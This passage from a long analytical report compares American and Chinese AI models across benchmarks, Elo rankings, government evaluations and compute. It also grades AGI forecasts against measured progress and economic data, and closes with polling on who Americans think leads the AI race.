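Stanford HAI instead expressed the 39 points as 2.7 percent of 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any predictions. Stanford HAI also reports that GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 15.2 percent in May 2023. The lead was larger than that percentage suggests, since a difference of 174 points is enough to win about 73 percent of comparisons.

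A 56 percent share shows that voters only slightly preferred the American model, which is useful for a company choosing a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the models' most advanced abilities. When both models answer an ordinary question well, voters have little besides style to compare, and few will check whether a model can work alone on a program for a day.

Stanford HAI cites research that questions Arena's rankings because companies may be able to test several versions of a model privately, and because training on Arena data improves a model's results there. It also wrote that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, but its figures for February 2025 put DeepSeek-R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1.

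Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages could be sounder if they compare ordinary test scores, because a zero on such a test means the model solved nothing. Neither The Next Web nor China Daily explains how the percentages were calculated. The Next Web says the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for coding by AI agents. China Daily leaves out the June figure and links the whole fall from 9 to 3 percent to a model that DeepSeek released in September, although half of that fall had happened by June.

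### How CAISI calculates ability

CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that weren't all given the same tests. It gives its five subject areas equal weight.

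The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing. In this statistical model they equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two AI models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI's earlier reports use a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds, and its later reports use one where 400 extra points multiply them by ten. The two scales are nearly the same, since 400 extra points on the earlier one multiply the odds by nine.

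CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. On the later version of the scale, where 400 points means a tenfold change in odds, they are about 14 times as high. Arena's ratings also use 400 points for a tenfold change, so its 39-point gap multiplies the odds of winning a vote by only 1.25.

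How large this difference looks depends on how hard the test is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. On very easy tasks that DeepSeek's model solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed over 99 percent of the time, so the two would look almost equal. On very hard tasks that DeepSeek's model solves 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 40 percent of the time. On a test split evenly between these easy and hard tasks, DeepSeek's model would score about 50 percent and GPT-5.5 about 70 percent, which few readers would recognise as a twelvefold difference in odds.

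A single ability score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 93 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, it scored 40 percent, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. A company that wants a mathematics tutor and a government worried about cyberattacks could reasonably disagree about how far behind China was.

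### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek's own technical report compared V4 Pro with American models on tests that DeepSeek had chosen. On those tests it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's detailed results show where the difference comes from:

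| Test | Subject | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
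| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro stays close to Opus 4.6 on the last four tests and beats it on two of them. It falls well behind on the other three, including both non-public ones. Developers can accidentally train a model on public questions, because these are widely available online, or tune it for well-known tests. A low score on unseen questions doesn't prove that DeepSeek did either, because the non-public tests also demand different skills, and V4 Pro may be worse at those.

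These tests are useful because they are secret, but this also makes them hard to trust, since outsiders can't check whether PortBench's questions are fair or whether CAISI marked the answers correctly. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and the accompanying statement described CAISI as helping to advance American leadership in AI.

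CAISI answers that it committed to the whole set of tests in advance and didn't choose any of them because of the results. This rules out the simplest kind of cheating, but CAISI could still have chosen subjects in which American models were already known to be strong. CAISI also ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

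The objection about secrecy applies fully only to PortBench. The private ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, and anyone can download CTF-Archive, where V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI also published a finding that didn't suit Lutnick: V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The estimate of an eight-month lag may be a little high, since Epoch AI puts it at four to six months for open-weight models, but there is no good reason to dismiss it as propaganda.

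The same pattern appeared with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of the six-month-old GPT-5.2, though it matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

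### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller than ever. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only a week earlier. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

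Moonshot's list included 12 tests of AI agents and 12 of image understanding, but none of hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. Using K3's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. But tests of agents and short coding tasks made up 58 percent of the index's weight, and scaling01 thinks these measure everyday usefulness more than general ability.

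Epoch AI hadn't yet scored K3, so scaling01 estimated its place on Epoch AI's index from the available results. The estimate, which is preliminary and based on few tests, placed K3 between two American models released in February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

British and American government testers concentrated on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

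The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

These results fit the British institute's finding, shortly before K3's release, that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed during 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap could still be large despite narrowing. The joint test covered only hacking. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to find out what the models could do, so the test measured abilities that ordinary customers couldn't fully use.

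### Models that companies keep to themselves

Comparisons of public models leave out the models that American companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but restricted access, and released the comparable Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. CAISI's April comparison covered only publicly released models, but its test of GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5.

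Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking gap, because no Chinese model was close to matching it, but it made the forward-looking gap look much longer. By extending past trends, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Using separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu gave an estimate of about nine months.

The Chinese lag would probably be longer if researchers dated models from their first use inside the company rather than from their release, since American companies have delayed some of their best models for safety reasons. Moonshot and DeepSeek presumably also use their models before releasing them, but they have published less about when that use begins, so nobody can calculate how much the lag would change.

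### Did distillation narrow the gap?

Distillation can help a company catch up cheaply. The company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside the companies knows how much these campaigns contributed to Chinese progress.

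scaling01 looked for an indirect sign and found that the leading Chinese laboratories had gained points on Artificial Analysis' index faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation would explain that. But scaling01 also lists other explanations. It is easier to follow than to lead, because the leader has shown what works. Companies can also train specifically for the skills in a popular index, and the comparison picked out the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest.

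The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may account for K3's weakness at hacking. American models refuse many requests to build attacks, so K3 may have had few answers to copy. K3 was near the frontier in designing web pages and writing code for AI chips, where American models answer freely. However, Moonshot may just have put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

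If distillation explains much of the narrowing, Chinese models would tend to stay a few months behind, since a company can't copy answers that no model has yet given, and American companies could widen the gap by preventing others from training on their models' outputs. Neither conclusion follows if Chinese engineers made most of the progress themselves.

### Chips

The gap between the two countries is wider in computing power than in test scores. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times what ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times what DeepSeek has.

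A company with so few chips has done well to stay within eight months, but Chinese experts quoted in China Daily still saw hardware as a weakness. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, said China needed to catch up in high-end chips. Yu Xiaohui, who used to lead a government research academy, said different Chinese chips often use incompatible software, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each chip.

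Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. A country that could run ten times as many AI researchers or hackers as another would be more powerful, even if their models were equally good.

### The gap widens in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, which has measured the gap for longer than most, reported in *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) that the American lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. In April 2026, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, at 54 points and GPT-5.5 at 60.

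On 27 October the company introduced a new version of its index. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, lists nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Huxiu reports that four long tasks for AI agents make up 55 percent of the score, and that tests with non-public questions or answers rose from 45 to 60 percent of the total.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure, was close to American models on the tests Bloomberg Intelligence used but far behind on the new ones. It scored 13 percent on autonomous scientific research, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On realistic software engineering it scored 28 percent, the best result among open-weight models, compared with 46 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Both comparisons date from the same autumn as the 3 percent figure.

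By 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47. Huxiu contrasts this 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January, but the January figure comes from an older version of the index with easier tests. On the new version, the gap grew from 12 points in October to 18 about six weeks later.

Most of that growth came from new American models. The top American score rose by 7 points after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models in November, while the top Chinese score rose by 1. Chinese companies were still improving their models, and Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 10 points higher than its predecessor. The chip rule that took effect on 19 November probably had little effect on the scores, since MiniMax and Zhipu released their models only two weeks later and must have done most of the training before then.

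Chinese models had also lost some of their price advantage. GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, about five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher. Other Chinese models may be cheaper.

Huxiu suspects the change will last because American laboratories increasingly use AI to do AI research. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's model development tasks in February and 26 percent in August. If that speeds up American work and Chinese laboratories can't match it, the gap should keep growing. But three American companies happened to release models in the same month, and a strong Chinese release could reverse much of the change. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nobody can yet convert the 18 points into months, because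 that would require scores for older American models on the new tests.

### Which headlines matched the evidence?

The headlines that put China eight months behind matched CAISI's results. They were also closer than any headline about parity to the other estimates that measured the gap in months. About half a year is a good estimate of the gap in the first half of 2026.

The April headlines accurately reported what Stanford HAI had written, so the problem was mainly the 2.7 percent figure itself. A headline saying that users slightly preferred the best American chatbot would have been true, though much less dramatic. Chow's "weeks" was correct on one index for a short time after K3's release, and Chow sensibly qualified the claim with "seemingly."

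Other headlines were ambiguous because "closes" can mean that a gap is shrinking or that it has gone. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) went on to explain that the top American systems were still more capable. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) used the same verb in September, before the American releases of the autumn. Both were defensible as descriptions of a trend in the preceding months.

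The December reports that China was slipping were also correct, based on an index whose figures are comparable from October onward. But they cover a very short period, and the comparison to January made them less accurate.

The race is therefore close in the sense that Chinese models trail American ones by months, and that gap limits how long American companies could pause before Chinese ones caught up. The evidence does not support the claim that China is about to take the lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and no Chinese model led the comparisons of overall ability in 2026 either.

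## Whether AGI commentary has matched the pace of progress

Between early 2025 and late 2026, AI improved at mathematics and programming faster than most forecasters expected, but it changed the economy much less than some of its promoters promised. Commentators who said in 2025 that progress was stalling were wrong about the technology, and executives who expected AI to transform ordinary work within a year were too early. Some of the best-known claims can't be judged because the speakers never said what would count as AGI.

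### METR's time horizons

The most quoted measure of how fast AI is progressing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it in March 2025, after timing experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving AI models the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds on half of attempts, with length measured by how long an expert takes, not how long the model works. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. The horizon is much shorter if users need more reliability, and for GPT-5 it was 25 minutes at 80 percent success.

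The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the doubling time is T months, then over m months the horizon grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(m/T)

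With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and would go from 1 hour to 47 over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, well above 27. Going from 1 hour to 27 in that time takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The two rates can differ because METR changed the tasks and growth sped up during the period. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still quoted a seven-month doubling time in February 2026, and at that rate the horizon would have reached only about 7 hours.

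The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI models than 2-minute ones. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If that is right, the early part of METR's chart exaggerated progress, but the growth since March 2025 was all in the harder range.

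Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's chart on social media, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers. The chart doesn't show that, because it covers well-defined software tasks and most office work isn't like that.

### What the laboratory heads predicted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September 2026 and marked only one correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's much older claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

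Five hand-picked predictions are a tiny sample, and this kind of scoring gives a forecast that comes true six months late the same score as one that never comes true. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, looked at lateness instead in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. That record is fairly good for a government that needs to know whether a change is one year away or twenty, though poor for anyone planning next quarter's budget.

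### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives many dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. With data up to July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take 16 months.

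The AI 2027 scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd adds that the scenario predicted $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of all the numerical predictions and results so others can check the grading.

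Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could fully take over programming was late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028, because time horizons were growing faster and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace an AI company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

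The forecast changed in November mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

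In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027. That date has not arrived, but the November update covers a very similar milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress themselves, put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Aschenbrenner's prediction of superintelligence about a year later is further from being tested.

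### GPT-5 and the sceptics

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. It scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of test results, about 3 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released 16 weeks earlier. Scores had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would have produced a gain of a little over 4 points in that time, so the release was slightly weak but not a stall. GPT-5 also scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but few users noticed the jump because they had been using the models in between.

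Some forecasters who took AGI seriously had hoped for faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. In the LessWrong thread, one reader took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose chart showed 4 hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained that the chart contained an error. The horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the rate on the chart, but at 1.04 times the rate in a central run of their model.

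After GPT-5 came out, Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". This was a reasonable reaction to the release, but one model couldn't prove that. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had named 2027, which was still more than a year away. By June 2026 the top score on Epoch AI's index had risen another 12.5 points, to 162.5, slightly faster than the earlier trend.

Two well-known articles that autumn attacked the influence of the idea of AGI more than the forecasts of its arrival. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a fixation on AGI was distracting Washington from putting existing AI to use. That advice could be right even if AGI is close, since a country needs practice with current AI to use later systems well. *MIT Technology Review* compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, partly because believers can keep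 postponing the date. The comparison fits people who promise AGI "soon" every year, but not forecasters who publish numbers and later report which were wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most durable sceptical argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that anyone who found their thesis more convincing after GPT-5 might not have understood it. Because the thesis is about the speed of adoption, the much better models of 2026 do not refute it, just as a disappointing model did not confirm it. Rapid productivity growth across the economy would be evidence against it.

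### Who erred, and in which direction

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Epoch AI scored a separate survey about 2025, and the results were more mixed.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
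|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Survey median: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking) | Survey median: 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
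| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of those seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

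Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read test scores too literally. Low scores often grow by multiplying rather than by adding a fixed number of points, so an improvement that takes a model from 2 to 4 percent on one test may take it from 10 to 20 percent on another, rather than from 10 to 12.

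Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing executives' hype. But he reports his misses, and most of the figures come from published tests. His title goes a little too far, since the survey median was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025 and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasters can also overreact to their own mistakes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low, as explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and its 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours came from a different set of tasks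 but was close to Cotra's original prediction.

Many forecasters are also overconfident. Carlini, an AI researcher, asked people to answer forecasting questions about AI in 2027 with ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

### Work that is hard to mark

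AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on these tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, and researchers can easily score the results. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three concentrated on programming and mathematics, and it cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

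METR included some work of that kind in its November tests. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research question requires similar judgment, so these results count against the idea that a model with a 27-hour horizon is equal to a researcher who has three days to work.

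In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more sweeping objection, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. The horizon, or length of task a model can complete with 80 percent success, was 33 times as long when estimated from each model's general test scores as when OpenAI observed it on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's models were reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

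The figure of 133 is probably too high. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80 percent success is reconstructed from Epoch AI's index, and it is about as long as the horizon METR measured in November at 50 percent success. A model's 80 percent horizon has to be shorter than its 50 percent horizon, and GPT-5's was less than a fifth as long. The comparison that uses the same models is fairer, though it also relies on a reconstruction. Company staff may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. But even if Naam's ratio of 33 is several times too large, models still do far worse on messy work than on METR's tasks.

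### Why the economy has moved less

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American output. When he included the stock market boom that came with the construction, the effect on GDP was about 0.6 percent.

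These gains come from people building and spending, not from AI doing useful work. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds small effects on productivity so far and attributes most of the recent improvement in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

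Business use is growing but still limited. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, although more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Carollo and colleagues say that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

Revenue forecasts were too low, but AI companies' sales are still tiny compared with the whole economy. Furman's figures imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion, so OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of it, and some of their customers are abroad. Revenue could double again without visibly changing national growth.

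Reliability also matters more in a job than in a test. Suppose an AI model does a ten-step job and gets each step right 80 percent of the time. If one mistake ruins the result, the model will finish the job correctly only about 11 percent of the time. A person can check each step, but checking uses up some of the time the model saved. A model can therefore improve a lot on tests before an employer can hand it a whole job.

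A forecaster can underestimate what models can do and still be right that the economy will barely change for a while. Todd and most of the other forecasters he examined correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The overclaiming came mainly from executives such as Altman, who expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. But Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still ahead.

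Investors are already betting that customers will find much more use for AI than they have so far. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that planned American data centres would require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took. The builders need that growth in use to repay their lenders, and better test scores alone won't be enough.

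### Can "deep hype" be told from a correct forecast?

In August 2025, the month GPT-5 was released, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves published the paper *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, which distinguishes ordinary hype from what he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment within a few years, when a product fails to do what its makers promised. Deep hype is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can yet show that the promise has failed, and money and attention keep coming.

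Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that "sociotechnical fictions" sustain such promises. These are imagined technologies that engineers and investors present through scenarios, prototypes and technical documents. Audiences don't recognise them as fiction because they look like science. Venture capitalists then fund companies because of the vision, which makes it look more credible and attracts more investment.

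This explains well how a belief can spread without proof, but it can't show that the belief is false. A correct forecast of a powerful new technology would also begin with an imagined machine, deep uncertainty and investors who hoped to get rich. The paper describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, which is the point Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about. In July 2025, a reader looking for deep hype would have had good reason to doubt Schmidt's prediction about mathematics, which Todd now counts as correct.

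If hype means going beyond the evidence available at the time, whether a claim came true doesn't settle whether it was hype. A wild guess that came true could still have been hype. Better criteria are whether the forecaster named a date and an observable result, gave reasons, and changed the forecast when the evidence changed. *AI 2027* meets these criteria well, even though its original predictions for 2025 were too early. The idea of deep hype is most useful for promises with no date or test.

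### Claims nobody can score

Musk's forecast gave a date but didn't say how to judge whether it had come true. AI Forecast Ledger marked it as missed, which seems fair, since no model in 2025 could do everything that people can. But by October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and a month later it still couldn't design a test that METR's staff wanted to use. Whether such a system is "smarter than any human" depends on which abilities the speaker counts. Greg Brockman's "AGI era" and Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived have the same problem. Krishnan, by contrast, declared a forecast wrong without saying what would have made it right.

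Claims about speed can be just as hard to check. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that phrases such as "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer. No such scale exists for AI. Counted in percentage points, a rise from 10 to 20 percent on a test is five times as big as a rise from 2 to 4 percent, while Todd would call the two doublings equal. Fithian's finding about short tasks shows that time horizons have the same weakness. It is much easier to check a forecast that, by a certain date, AI will prove a particular theorem or a company will earn a certain sum.

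## What the public believes and whether race messages persuade

Most Americans say it matters that their country leads in AI, but when pollsters make them choose, most prefer stricter rules to keeping the lead. Many also believe China is already ahead. In a 2018 experiment, telling people that America had to stay ahead of China didn't change their views on military spending or cooperation.

### Who do people think is ahead?

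Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. The best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones at the time, so only the 12 percent who chose the United States gave the answer that test results support. But Pew asked about AI in general, and someone thinking of robots or cheap models could make a case for China.

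Public First, a London consultancy, got nearly the opposite result to Pew's when it polled Americans in 2026 for its own report. According to Futurism, 51 percent said the United States was ahead, 24 percent said China was, and 25 percent didn't know. These figures add up to 100, so Public First apparently didn't offer "about equal" as an answer, but that can't explain the difference, because among people who named one country, three in four chose China in Pew's survey and only one in three did in Public First's. The samples may have contained different kinds of people, or earlier questions may have influenced the answers. Many Americans probably don't hold this opinion firmly, and a headline about who they think is winning depends heavily on which poll the reporter picked.

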